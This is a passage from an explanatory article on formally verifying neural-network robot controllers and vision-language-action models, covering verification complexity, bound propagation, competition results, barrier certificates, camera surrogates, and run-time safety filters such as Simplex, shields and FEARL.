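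Katz and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-complete, so a method that avoids this explosion for every network probably doesn't exist. Their proof turns a famous logic puzzle, 3-SAT, into a verification query. The puzzle asks whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a list of clauses like "a or b or not c". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, a single ReLU unit can evaluate a clause with the three terms q1, q2 and q3:

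y = 1 − relu(1 − (q1 + q2 + q3))

This gives 1 if at least one term is true and 0 if none is. For "not c", the network computes 1 − c. A few more units keep the inputs close to 0 or 1. The results for n clauses add up to n only if every clause holds, so the output can reach n exactly when the puzzle has a solution. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore also be fast on 3-SAT, for which nobody has found a fast general method.

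NP-completeness only describes the worst case. The Reluplex algorithm lets its trial solution violate some of the ReLU equations, repairs them one at a time, and splits a unit into its active and inactive cases only when it has to. Many units never need splitting, and the textbook *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (2021) identifies delaying the splits as the key idea. The first ACAS Xu proofs still took from seconds to days, and some never finished. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) reports that three tools have now answered all 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of about two minutes each.

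### Bounding the output

Much of this progress comes from bound propagation. For each layer, the verifier computes a range guaranteed to contain every value the layer can take, then uses it to compute the next layer's range. If the final range contains no forbidden output, the property holds. If it does, the result is inconclusive, because the computed range may be wider than the true one.

The network y = relu(x + 1) − relu(x) shows how this happens. For x between 0 and 1, both units are active, so y = (x + 1) − x = 1. Interval arithmetic, the simplest kind of bound propagation, handles each unit separately:

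| Range of x | relu(x + 1) | relu(x) | Computed range of y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 to 1 | 0 to 2 |
| 0 to 0.5 | 1 to 1.5 | 0 to 0.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 1.5 to 2 | 0.5 to 1 | 0.5 to 1.5 |

The range in the first row includes y = 0 because the calculation combines the smallest value of relu(x + 1), which occurs at x = 0, with the largest value of relu(x), which occurs at x = 1. Splitting the interval once halves the error, which is enough to prove that y never falls below 0.4. With k equal pieces, the computed range is 1 ± 1/k.

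Splitting soon becomes impractical as the number of inputs grows. Halving the range of each of d inputs produces 2^d cells, and the verifier has to check all of them. The five inputs of ACAS Xu give 32 cells. A small greyscale image of 96 × 96 pixels gives 2^9,216, a number with more than 2,700 digits.

Verifiers can avoid some of this splitting by tracking how values depend on each other, for example with zonotopes. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) defines a zonotope as a centre plus a set of directions, each multiplied by its own number between −1 and 1. In the example, x becomes 0.5 + 0.5ε and x + 1 becomes 1.5 + 0.5ε, where ε is that number. Both contain the same ε, so subtracting x from x + 1 cancels it and gives exactly 1 without any splitting.

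This cancellation is exact only while each unit is certain to be active or certain to be inactive. If x ranges from −1 to 1, relu(x) has a kink at 0, and the verifier has to enclose it between two straight lines. The upper line is (x + 1)/2, and the lower line can be αx for any α between 0 and 1. Setting α = 0 gives a computed maximum of 2 for y, while α = 1 gives the correct maximum of 1. The verifier α,β-CROWN, which won the 2026 competition, uses gradient ascent to tune its bounds.

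If the bounds are still too loose, the verifier splits the problem in two, with an undecided unit active in one subproblem and inactive in the other. It drops each subproblem once the bounds settle it. This procedure, called branch and bound, can still take exponential time, but the number of cases depends on the number of undecided units, which may be small even when the image has many pixels.

### How large a network verifiers can handle

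In the main track of the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN answered 3,164 of 3,373 queries. These are some of its results:

| Network | Parameters | Set of inputs | Queries answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight variables | 186 of 186 |
| VGGNet16 image classifier | 138 million | Changes to between one and all 150,528 pixel values | 18 of 18 |
| Indoor object classifiers | 0.5 to 7.4 million | Tiny camera movements | 99 of 100 |
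| Traffic sign classifiers | 0.9 to 1.8 million | Small changes to every pixel | 36 of 45 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Changes of up to 1/255 to every pixel | 123 of 200 |

VGGNet16 was the largest network in the competition, but the far smaller transformers were harder to verify, even though the benchmark's designers had already simplified them. The two transformers have only two or three layers and classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. They were harder partly because the designers had removed the easy queries, and also because transformers contain operations that are harder to enclose between straight lines than a ReLU. VLAs are built from transformers, so the transformer row matters most for them. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) certifies the attention computation in individual layers of GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters,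 but not the model's output.

A verifier answers a query by either proving the property or finding a counterexample. All 36 of α,β-CROWN's answers for traffic signs were counterexamples, so it proved none of these networks robust. Finding these failures is still useful, since a developer can correct the network before anyone relies on it.

The sets of inputs are also very small. The indoor classifiers come from research on robot vision, and their queries cover camera movements of, for example, a hundredth of a millimetre. Most image queries in the competition test local robustness, meaning that slightly altering one particular image doesn't change the output. A cloned car that brakes only when its dashboard light is on could pass such a test on every recorded image, because switching the light on changes some pixels by far more than the query allows. ACAS Xu avoids this weakness because its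 inputs are physical quantities. An engineer can describe a dangerous encounter by giving a range for each quantity, whereas nobody can describe "every image with a pedestrian ahead" as ranges of pixel values.

Developers can train networks to be easier to verify, but this makes them somewhat less accurate. In one of the competition's benchmarks, a network trained this way classified 83.5% of small photographs correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that the result was robust to changes of 2/255 per pixel for 66.0% of the photographs. For changes of 8/255, a network of the same design classified only 57.2% correctly, and the verifier could prove robustness for 35.5%. A wider version of the first network was slightly more accurate but harder to verify. The verifier proved robustness for only 60.3% of the photographs and ran out of time on 14%.

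Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 competing tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample. The winner gave one such answer, and another tool gave 94. The runner-up, Vibecheck, which its developers built in two months with an AI coding assistant, gave none. Many verifiers also assume exact arithmetic, but a robot's computer only approximates it. Ladner and colleagues want competitors to eventually output proofs that a separate program can check.

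### Following the closed loop step by step

Each action a robot takes changes its controller's next input, so a proof about a single output doesn't show that the robot stays safe. To cover the closed loop, verifiers compute reachable sets. They start with a box of possible states, bound the actions the controller could take in it, and apply the dynamics f to get a new box, repeating this for each time step. If no box contains a forbidden state, the robot is safe from every starting state for that length of time. Verisig, POLAR and ReachNN do this for controllers that receive a short list of numbers, such as position and speed.

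Small errors in a computed bound can grow quickly from step to step. Suppose a drone has drifted s metres to the side and its controller corrects half of the drift at each step, so that s(t+1) = s(t) + a(t) with a(t) = −s(t)/2. If the drone starts within 1 metre of its path, it will be within a millimetre after ten steps. Interval arithmetic adds the range of s, which is ±1, to the range of a, which is ±0.5, as if the two were unrelated. This gives ±1.5 metres after one step and about ±58 metres after ten. Cutting the starting interval into 1,000 pieces reduces the final range to about ±6 centimetres, which is still about 60 times too wide.

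Tracking the dependence of a on s would solve this example completely, because s − s/2 is s/2. But real controllers have undecided units and real dynamics are curved, so each step adds some excess that carries over to the next. Such proofs therefore tend to cover short periods. Geng and colleagues, whose work on camera-driven controllers appears below, verify 20 steps, which is 0.4 seconds for a cart balancing a pole.

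### Learned certificates

Certificates avoid the build-up of errors because they require a proof about only one step. A barrier certificate defines a set of states. The verifier has to show that no state in the set violates the specification, and that from every state in the set, the controller's action keeps the robot in the set. By induction, a robot that starts in the set never leaves it. The proof for the car approaching a stop sign used this method, with the set of states from which the car could still stop in time.

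A Lyapunov function proves that a system settles at a target. It assigns each state a number V, which is zero at the target and positive everywhere else, and the controller must reduce V at every step. For the drifting drone, V = s² works because every step divides V by four.

Engineers once had to find such functions by hand, but they can now train a second network to serve as the certificate, often together with the controller. The trained certificate is only a candidate and may fail at some states. Researchers therefore combine the certificate, the controller and the dynamics into one network and use a verifier to determine whether any state in the region breaks the conditions.

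The 2026 competition included a check of this kind for a simulated quadrotor drone that moves in a vertical plane and has six state variables. Each of 80 queries covered a ring-shaped region of all states with V between two values. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck both proved 68 of the queries and found counterexamples to the other 12. The other tools proved none. In a second benchmark, with safety certificates for control tasks with two to six state variables, three tools answered all 12 queries, proving six and finding counterexamples to the other six. So verifiers can now both confirm correct certificates and catch faulty ones, at least for small systems.

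A certificate has no time limit, but it must hold throughout its region, and the number of cells needed to cover a region can grow exponentially with the number of state variables. The quadrotor proofs also apply only to the benchmark's approximation of the physics, a small ReLU network trained to imitate the drone's dynamics. Like ACAS Xu, both benchmarks give the controller the state directly rather than through a camera.

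### The missing equation for the camera

A verifier can compute bounds for the controller C and often for the dynamics f, but not for the camera P, which has no equation. It also can't allow for every possible image, because some arrangement of pixels will make almost any controller do almost anything. Researchers therefore replace the camera with a surrogate, a model that the verifier can handle.

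Geometry can provide the surrogate when the scene is simple. The edges of a runway are straight lines of known length, so an aircraft's position and angle determine where they appear in the image, and one can calculate bounds for the affected pixels. Geng and colleagues say that such geometric abstractions work well for runway landing and lane keeping but struggle in unstructured environments. Modeling a kitchen or a busy street this way would require a formula for every object and surface.

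Generative image models instead use recorded images to learn the mapping. Most researchers have used a conditional generative adversarial network, or cGAN, which takes the state and a few random numbers, called latent variables, and produces a realistic image. Joining the cGAN to the controller produces a single network that takes only the state and the latent variables, which greatly reduces the number of inputs. A benchmark for a taxiing aircraft, for example, has only four inputs: the distance from the centre line, the heading error and two latent variables. Nine tools in the 2026 competition answered all 60 queries about it.

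The latent variables are meant to represent everything that varies in an image apart from the state, such as the background or the light. They have no physical meaning, so nobody knows which range of values corresponds to the conditions the robot will meet. Researchers choose a wide range to be safe, so the verifier has to consider many images the camera would never produce.

### A deterministic world model

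Geng and colleagues remove the latent variables. Their deterministic world model is a network P̂ that generates one 96 × 96 greyscale image for each state. The state has only a few numbers and the image has thousands of pixels, so the model can't reproduce every detail. Its training therefore concentrates on the details that affect the controller.

To find these details, the researchers slide a small blank patch across each recorded image I and measure how much the controller's action changes. This is an intervention on the image, and it shows which pixels influence the action. Each pixel (i, j) receives a score ψ(i, j) between 0 and 1, based on the average change over all the patches that cover it. The first of two training losses compares the generated image Î with the recorded one:

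L(rec) = average over pixels of w(i, j) · (Î(i, j) − I(i, j))²

w(i, j) = w(low) + (w(high) − w(low)) · ψ(i, j)

Errors therefore count for more where the controller is sensitive. The second loss compares the actions that the two images produce, and training minimises a weighted sum of both:

L(ctrl) = ‖C(Î) − C(I)‖²

L = L(rec) + λ · L(ctrl)

The experiments use λ = 0.1. In Mountain Car, adding the second loss cut the average error in the controller's action from 0.248 to 0.018 but made the images slightly less accurate. Very large values of λ barely reduce the action error further and make the images much worse. Geng and colleagues warn that the model then fits the controller rather than the camera.

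### Choosing where to split

The verifier divides the starting states into cells and computes 20 steps of reachable sets for each cell. It uses these sets to derive a robustness interval that contains the margin by which each run from the cell meets or misses the specification. The verifier proves the cell safe if the whole interval is at or above zero, and unsafe if the whole interval is below zero. Otherwise, the cell stays unknown and needs splitting.

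A cell can be unknown because it really does contain both safe and unsafe starting states, or because the bounds are too loose. To tell these apart, Geng and colleagues run 1,000 cheap simulations and fit a statistical model that predicts the margin for any starting state. If the predicted margin changes sign within a cell, the algorithm cuts along the dimension in which it varies most. Otherwise it treats the bounds as loose. It then tries halving the cell along each dimension d, simulates a run from the centre of each half, and adds up the differences between the controller's actions in the two runs:

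S(d) = Σ |C(P̂(s1(t))) − C(P̂(s2(t)))|

Here s1 and s2 are the states in the two simulated runs. The algorithm cuts along the dimension with the largest score, because a cut that separates the controller's actions also narrows the range of images and actions that the verifier has to bound. The statistical model only guides the search, so if it is wrong, verification takes longer but doesn't produce a false proof.

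The cart that balances a pole shows why this helps. The cart's speed has little effect on whether the pole stays up during the 20 steps, so a rule based only on the predicted margin almost never splits the speed range, and leaves 63% of starting states unknown. But speed changes where the cart appears in later images. The action-guided rule uses a third of its splits on speed and leaves 8.18% unknown. Halving all four dimensions at once, which creates 16 cells each time, leaves 21.88% unknown in the same 800 seconds.

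| System | Interval width, cGAN | Interval width, deterministic model | Starting states left unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 0.963 | 0.014 | 8.18% |
| Mountain Car | 0.322 | 0.173 | 1.01% |
| Pendulum | 1.533 | 0.793 | 4.31% |
| Braking car | 1.832 | 0.477 | 55.55% |

The robustness intervals, measured on the same ten starting boxes for each system, are 1.9 to 69 times narrower than with the cGAN. However, for the braking car, the system closest to a real robot, more than half of the starting states remain unknown. The settled share of each system also includes any states that the verifier proved unsafe.

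On average, the camera model and the controller account for 67% to 78% of the remaining excess width, and the dynamics account for the rest. Tighter bounds take too long to compute because covering all the starting states requires thousands of boxes. The method that Geng and colleagues chose takes one to two seconds per box. On the braking car, a slower method gives intervals about a third as wide but takes around 100 seconds per box.

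### What the proof covers

Geng and colleagues prove a property of the loop with the surrogate camera, and they state that their certificates do not hold for the real system. To show how close the two are, they measured how far the surrogate loop deviated from the original across 20 test runs per system. The average deviation was 0.07% to 0.8% of the range of the state variables in three of the systems, and 4.45% for the braking car. The original loop is also a simulation, so these figures do not measure the further gap between simulated images and those from a physical camera.

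An average deviation isn't enough to extend a proof from the surrogate car to the original, because one large deviation can cause a crash. Geng and colleagues suggest bounding the deviation statistically, but leave that to future work. If such a bound showed that the two loops almost always stay within 10 centimetres of each other, a proof that the surrogate car stops with 20 centimetres to spare would mean that the original car almost certainly stops in time. This guarantee would be probabilistic and would apply only to conditions like those in which the deviation was measured.

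A real camera can produce many different images of the same state, depending on the weather, the time of day and the background. A cGAN is meant to cover some of this variation, though it does so crudely. The deterministic model gives narrower intervals but leaves this variation out. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that their model may perform poorly with cluttered backgrounds or large changes in lighting.

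A surrogate can also hide causal misidentification. The model for the braking car generates its images from distance and speed alone. If the real images included a dashboard light that came on after braking, the light could be on or off at the same distance and speed, but the model would generate the same image in both cases. The proof would not cover the feedback that makes the real car fail. Adding the light to the state would fix this, but only a developer who already suspected the light would think to add it. Whether a model of the environment can be trusted is a separate question that affects every kind of guarantee.

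Finally, these networks are tiny. Based on the layer sizes Geng and colleagues list, the controller has about 37,000 parameters and the camera model about 31,000. OpenVLA, one of the earlier VLAs, has about 7 billion, nearly 200,000 times as many as the controller and about 50 times as many as VGGNet16. VLAs also process written instructions. Those that use flow matching run part of the network several times to produce one movement, so a verifier would have to carry its bounds through every pass.

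Some end-to-end controllers are small enough to verify. The network that steered NVIDIA's car in 2016 had only about 250,000 parameters, well within the range of current verifiers, and the main obstacle to verifying it would be its camera input. With VLAs, both size and camera input are obstacles. Some researchers therefore prefer to leave the large network unproved and verify a much smaller safety module that runs beside it.

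## The case for keeping the guarantee outside the network

Engineers can overrule a controller without understanding it. They can let an unverified network propose each action and have a small separate component check it, passing safe actions on and replacing the others. Only the small component then needs a proof. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) points out that this proof doesn't get harder as the main controller gets more complex, and that engineers don't have to repeat it when the controller changes. Both advantages matter for VLAs, which are very large and which developers keep retraining.

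The main controller can even be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity, and the aircraft dived more than 9,000 feet in under ten seconds. Its Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System then levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

A similar component could stop the car that brakes only when its dashboard light is on. If a separate sensor measured the distance to the pedestrian, the component would brake in time regardless of what the network had learned about the light. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) describes this as separating capability from authority.

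### Simplex and shields

A safety check must consider the robot's future states as well as its current one. *Human-AI Safety* (2024) explains that an action that looks harmless now can lead to a state from which nothing can prevent a disaster. For example, a car heading toward a wall two feet away at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but it can't stop in time. Hobbs's group therefore distinguishes the constraint set, which contains every state that breaks no rule, from the safe set, which contains the states from which the robot can keep obeying the rules forever.

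The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, keeps a robot in the safe set with a simple, verified backup controller and a decision module. At each step, the decision module predicts the state after the proposed action. If that state is in the safe set, the action goes ahead. Otherwise the backup controller takes over. The rule for the car approaching a stop sign was a decision module of this kind, with full braking as the backup, and the same proof by induction applies.

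The safe set for a complicated robot may be impossible to write down in advance. The decision module can instead simulate the backup manoeuvre from the predicted state, and accept the action only if the manoeuvre breaks no rule and ends in a state already known to be safe. The F-16 system does this by comparing its predicted recovery path with a map of the terrain. A car can end its manoeuvre by stopping, but an aeroplane has to end in something like a circle that it can safely keep flying.

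*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) shows that such checks make it unnecessary to verify the backup controller. If the backup controller fails to produce a safe plan at some step, the robot can follow the last plan that passed. In one of the paper's case studies, neural networks steered groups of simulated F-16s without collisions, although the networks occasionally gave unsafe commands.

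The word "shield" originally meant a component that software generates from a rule in temporal logic, a notation for statements about sequences of events. Suppose a warehouse door closes ten seconds after a warning light comes on, and a robot needs four seconds to drive through. If the robot enters after eight seconds, it breaks no rule at that moment because the door is still open, but it will be in the doorway when the door closes. The software uses the rule and a model of the door to calculate that the robot may enter only during the first six seconds. After that, the shield replaces "enter" with "wait".

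*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017) stresses that a shield doesn't depend on the inner workings of the controller. The paper says the main downside is that a shield needs a model of which actions are unsafe and when, but argues that such a model is unavoidable if the permitted actions depend on the state of the environment.

### Reachability and barrier functions

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability is a way to compute the safe set, even for a robot that faces disturbances such as wind. Let ℓ(s) be the safety margin in state s, such as the distance to a wall. Let V(s) be the smallest margin the robot will ever have from then on if it chooses the best actions a and meets the worst disturbances w. Then

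V(s) = min( ℓ(s), max over a of min over w of V(f(s, a, w)) )

The Hamilton-Jacobi equation is the continuous-time version of this. The safe set consists of the states where V is at least zero. A computer usually stores V on a grid and updates the values until they stop changing. With 100 grid points per variable, the grid for a car described by position and speed has 10,000 points, while the grid for a drone with six state variables has a trillion.

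A car driving straight at a wall needs no grid. If the wall is d metres away, the car's speed is v and it can brake at a rate b, its smallest margin is the distance left once it has stopped:

V = d − v²/(2b)

Control barrier functions use a function of this type to correct actions gradually. A barrier function h is at least zero throughout the safe set. The filter, another name for a shield, requires every action to satisfy the barrier condition

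dh/dt ≥ −γh

where γ is a positive constant. The faster h may fall, the larger it has to be, so it never drops below zero. As *Verification Framework for the Union of Control Barrier Functions* (2026) defines it, h counts as a control barrier function only if every state in the safe set leaves the robot at least one available action that satisfies the condition. The filter then looks for the permitted action u that is closest to the network's proposal u(net):

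minimise ‖u − u(net)‖² subject to dh/dt ≥ −γh

For the car, we can use V as h. The condition then limits the acceleration a to

a ≤ b(γh/v − 1)

The table shows what this permits at 10 m/s, with γ = 1 per second and an assumed braking rate of 5 m/s². The last column gives the true value of h if the road allows braking at only 2.5 m/s².

| Distance to wall | h as the filter computes it | Highest permitted acceleration | True h on the slippery road |
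|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | 5 m/s² | 10 m |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 m/s² | 0 m |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² | −5 m |
| 10 m | 0 m | −5 m/s² | −10 m |

A Simplex decision module would leave the controller alone until the car was about 10 metres from the wall, then brake fully. The barrier filter prevents acceleration once the car is 20 metres away and requires harder braking as the car gets closer. Hobbs's group notes that abrupt switching can wear out machinery and alarm passengers, but that the smoother barrier filter takes more computation.

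### When the brakes do less than the model predicts

As in the stop-sign example, a car at 10 m/s that brakes at 5 m/s² needs 10 metres to stop. If wet leaves reduce the braking to 2.5 m/s², it needs 20 metres. The barrier filter still lets the car keep its speed 20 metres from the wall, and a moment later a crash is unavoidable. At 15 metres, the filter computes that the car has 5 metres to spare, but it is 5 metres short. The Simplex module waits until 10 metres to brake, and the car hits the wall at about 7 m/s.

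Neither proof contains a mistake, but the figure for b is a claim about what braking causes, and on this road the claim is false. An engineer who estimated b from driving logs could easily get it wrong, for the same reason as with the log of the remote-controlled arm. Drivers who notice leaves or ice tend to slow down early and brake gently, so most of the hard stops in a log happen on good roads. Braking tests on different surfaces would avoid this.

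Designers can also plan for the worst case. If b may lie anywhere between 2.5 and 5, reachability analysis treats the road as a disturbance and gives V = d − v²/5. The car is then safe on the leaves, but on a dry road it has to allow 20 metres to stop when 10 would be enough. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (2016) gives conditions under which a disturbed system stays within a relaxed version of the intended set, even if it leaves the intended set itself.

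Moving the guarantee outside the network still requires a causal model, but a much smaller one. The filter for the car needs a model of how braking affects distance and speed, but not of why pedestrians cross or what traffic signs look like.

### A safety module small enough to verify

A shield that checks every action takes computing time, its replacements may serve the task badly, and developers don't know in advance how often the robot will need it. Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026), in *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, address these problems by combining a shield with a small verified network. Their system, FEARL, splits the robot's controller in two:

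- The large part, called the Controller, takes in the camera image and the instruction. It outputs a context vector z of 12 to 128 numbers, each between −1 and 1.
- The Safety module is a network with two layers of 32 units. It receives z together with readings s from simple safety sensors, and chooses the action.

Each safety rule names a region R of sensor readings and the actions that are forbidden there. The verifier has to show that

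if s is in R, the action chosen for (s, z) is not forbidden, for every possible z

Because the guarantee holds for every possible context vector z, the proof doesn't depend on the large network that produces z. The network may misinterpret the instruction or detect objects that aren't there, but no z it sends can make the verified module choose a forbidden action.

In the indoor task, a simulated wheeled robot drives to a coloured area named in the instruction. Its safety sensor is a laser scanner that measures distances along 11 rays across the front half-circle. One of the five rules forbids driving forward when the three middle rays all read 0.2 metres or less. The other rules forbid driving forward or turning towards an obstacle on the left or right.

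The verifier divides the module's input space into a certified region and a remainder. In the certified region, the robot carries out the module's action without a further check. In the remainder, a shield compares the action with the rules and replaces it if necessary. Verification happens once, before the robot is used. It took between 23 seconds and 55 minutes per task.

| Task | Certified volume | Success without shield | Violations without shield | Success with shield | Violations with shield | Actions replaced |
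|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional playground | 99.4% | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0.09% |
| Indoor, custom Controller | 78.9% | 73.1% | 1.3% | 71.3% | 0% | 0.12% |
| Indoor, VLA as Controller | 91.2% | 80.1% | 2.7% | 68.2% | 0% | 1.13% |
| Outdoor, four-legged robot | 82.7% | 89.6% | 1.6% | 87.2% | 0% | 0.74% |

The shield eliminated violations in every task, but its effect on performance varied widely. With the VLA, it replaced only about one action in 90, yet the success rate fell by 12 percentage points, more than four times the violation rate it removed. The VLA version also had a larger certified volume than the custom one, so certified volume is a poor guide to how much a shield will interfere. Corsi and colleagues explain that interference also depends on how often the robot enters the uncertified region and what it tries to do there.

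The rules themselves may have contributed. This robot can only turn left, turn right or drive forward. If obstacles are close on both sides, the rules together forbid all three actions, so the shield has no action to choose from.

The researchers also ran a version on a physical robot in a space of about 2.5 by 1.8 metres. The robot had no collisions in 18 episodes with the shield, but collided in 27.8% of episodes without it. The success rate was 61.1% either way. Eighteen episodes are too few to show that collisions are rare, but the contrast suggests that the shield works outside the simulator. In one run, a tracking device gave the robot a wrong position and it lost its way, but it still avoided obstacles because the laser scanner doesn't use that position.

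### What the FEARL bound is worth

The verifier does not prove that every point of the certified region is safe. It establishes, with 99.99% confidence, that the module breaks a rule in at most 0.5% of the region's volume. Corsi's group derives a limit on violations from this:

share of steps with a violation ≤ ρ · D · μ

Here ρ is the 0.5%, μ is the certified share of the input space, and D measures how unevenly the robot uses that space. If the robot spread its time evenly over all possible inputs, D would be 1, and the bound for the custom indoor version would be 0.005 × 0.789, or about 0.4%. If it spends its time evenly in 1% of the volume, D is 100 and the bound rises to about 39%, because in the worst case all of the faulty volume lies in that 1%.

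A robot could plausibly spend all its time in 1% of the volume. The module in this task has 23 inputs, so a robot that used 82% of the range of each would stay within about 1% of the volume. If it used half of each range, it would stay within about a ten-millionth of the volume, and the bound would be far above 100%, so it would rule nothing out.

The bound on lost performance has the same weakness. It is the product of the number of steps, D, the uncertified share, and the highest possible return. For the VLA version, even with D = 1, this is 500 × 0.088 = 44 times the highest possible return, so the bound would hold even if the shield ruined every run.

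The absence of violations is therefore an experimental result, and the bound doesn't explain it. In these tasks, a shield with five rules and three actions takes almost no time to run, so it could check every action, including those in the certified region. The robot would then obey the rules whenever some permitted action existed, whatever the module did. Certification could still show developers which inputs the module handles badly. It could also save time on robots with continuous movements, where a shield may have to search for a safe replacement.

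### Adding a filter to an existing VLA

FEARL requires developers to train the Safety module with or after the Controller. *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) instead adds a barrier filter to a finished VLA without retraining it. At the start, a vision-language model uses the instruction and the scene to identify the one object most likely to get in the way. An object detector finds it in the image, and depth cameras measure its shape as a cloud of points. The software then fits one ellipsoid around the obstacle and another around the robot's gripper assembly. The barrier function h is the distance between the ellipsoids. The filter adjusts the VLA's movements to satisfy the barrier condition, which takes about 0.36 milliseconds per step.

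In tests over 1,600 simulated episodes with added obstacles, the filter raised the share of episodes without a collision from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success also rose, from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the unfiltered robot often knocked over obstacles that then hid the object it had to pick up. So a filter doesn't always reduce performance, at least for a controller that collides this often. But on the longest tasks, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

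Hu and colleagues also prove that the gripper assembly will never hit the obstacle if the software has identified the right obstacle and the ellipsoids completely enclose both objects. Collisions still occurred in 31.1% of episodes. They attribute these to mistakes in naming, locating and measuring obstacles, and to contact with parts of the arm that the filter doesn't cover. One processing step discards the 20% of points farthest from the obstacle's centre as probable errors, so the ellipsoid can easily be too small.

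Later work addresses some of these limits. *VLPSA* (2026) aims to protect the robot's full body, and *Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (2026) extends filtering to several arm segments and moving hazards. *LIBERO-Safety* (2026) argues that correcting one action at a time suits VLAs poorly because they predict a whole sequence of movements at once. Its filter corrects the movements together and has steered a real arm around a bottle while the arm completed its task.

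Some recent run-time checkers are neural networks. *Pre-VLA* (Sun, Guo and colleagues, 2026) trains one to predict whether a VLA's next movements will lead to failure, and raises average success on a simulated benchmark from 30.79% to 37.62%. But the checker misses 2% of the invalid movements in a test set, and nobody has proved anything about which ones it misses. It may make a robot more reliable, but giving it the final decision on each movement doesn't provide a formal guarantee.

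### Filters need trustworthy measurements

A shield acts on its estimate of the robot's state, so if that estimate is wrong, the robot can be unsafe even though the shield's proof is correct. The shield can allow for errors of bounded size. For example, if a car's distance sensor may be wrong by up to a metre, the shield can subtract a metre from every reading. An obstacle that the sensor misses completely is a much worse problem, because there is no reading to correct.

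The physical FEARL robot shows how this could happen. When the laser scanner gets no valid reading along a ray, the software records the maximum distance of 3 metres. A surface that reflects the laser away, such as a mirror, could therefore look like open space. The software also averages each ray over the last three to five scans, at about ten scans per second. Suppose it averages five scans, and a person's leg appears 10 centimetres in front of a robot whose path was clear. After four scans of the leg, the average is still (4 × 0.1 + 3)/5 = 0.68 metres, above the 0.2-metre threshold, so the rule takes effect only after the fifth scan, about half a second after the leg appears. At its simulated top speed, the robot would have driven about 12 centimetres by then.

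The rules can also miss thin obstacles. Each rule applies only when at least two neighbouring rays read low, and neighbouring rays are about 6 centimetres apart at 20 centimetres from the scanner. A narrow chair leg at that distance would not trigger any rule.

Supporters of run-time assurance can answer that simple sensors are still much easier to check than a VLA's perception. Aircraft designers add monitors that detect stale or implausible readings. The F-16 system does not activate when a subsystem it relies on has failed, since a faulty navigation unit could make it roll the aircraft upside down and pull towards the ground. This leaves the pilot without protection until the fault clears. A robot that can stop safely can do so when a fault occurs, instead of continuing without protection.

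### Filters can block the task

Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Neural Simplex Architecture* that in the traditional Simplex design, the backup controller keeps control forever once it has taken over. Their version returns control to the network when it is safe, and retrains it while the system runs so that it proposes fewer unsafe actions.

Barrier filters can also leave a robot stuck. If a robot always heads straight for a goal behind a wide, flat crate, the filter removes the part of each movement that points into the crate. The robot slides along the front until it is directly opposite the goal, then stops. If somebody pushes it sideways, it returns to the same spot. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) is about resting points of this kind. The robot satisfies its safety specification but never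 reaches the goal, which is a failure of liveness. *Adaptive GR(1) Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) covers ways to repair a shield's specification so that progress remains possible.

For a cloned controller, an intervention also creates a distribution shift. Hu's group saw the filter lift the arm over an obstacle to heights rare in the training data, where the VLA behaved erratically and couldn't resume the task. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) proposes collecting more diverse demonstrations, so that the training data covers more of the states a filter may push the robot into.

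How much a filter interferes also affects whether people leave it switched on. One pilot told researchers that a single false activation of the F-16 system would probably make pilots turn it off. Its designers therefore ranked "do no harm" and "do not interfere" above "prevent collisions". They measured how late pilots would pull up, and concluded that an automatic recovery would not be a nuisance if it began less than 1.5 seconds before it was too late to avoid a collision. A larger safety margin might have protected fewer pilots, because more of them might have turned the system off.

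### Dangers that depend on meaning

The FEARL rules cover distances and positions. Corsi's group acknowledges that the rules can't cover a requirement like not putting a glass near the edge of a table, because the safety sensors don't show which object is a glass. Similarly, *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) points out that a collision filter can't detect the danger when a robot hands somebody a knife.

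Kim and colleagues argue that safety has three parts: staying within physical limits, choosing actions that make sense in context, and behaving as the people nearby expect. Safety training inside the network can't guarantee the first, because nothing stops the robot when the training fails. A physical filter can't check the other two, and a language model that reviews plans can't react fast enough to prevent a collision. They conclude that a robot needs several independent modules. In their design, monitors assess the risks, and every command has to pass through a decision gate, which rejects unsuitable plans, and an action gate, which corrects the final commands.

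The main example is a household robot carrying a hot pan when a child walks into its path. A decision gate with a fixed rule against hot objects near children might freeze the robot in the middle of the room, still holding the pan. In the proposed design, the monitor instead enlarges the forbidden zone around the child, for example from the 0.3 metres that would prevent a collision to 1 metre. The action gate can enforce this zone like any other, so the robot slows down and puts the pan somewhere farther away.

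This suggests that filters can handle some dangers that depend on meaning. "Keep glasses 10 centimetres from the edge" is an ordinary distance constraint once something has identified the glass and the edge. *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) cites work by Brunke and colleagues that already enforces semantic constraints with barrier functions, and *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) pursues filters that adapt to constraints in ordinary language.

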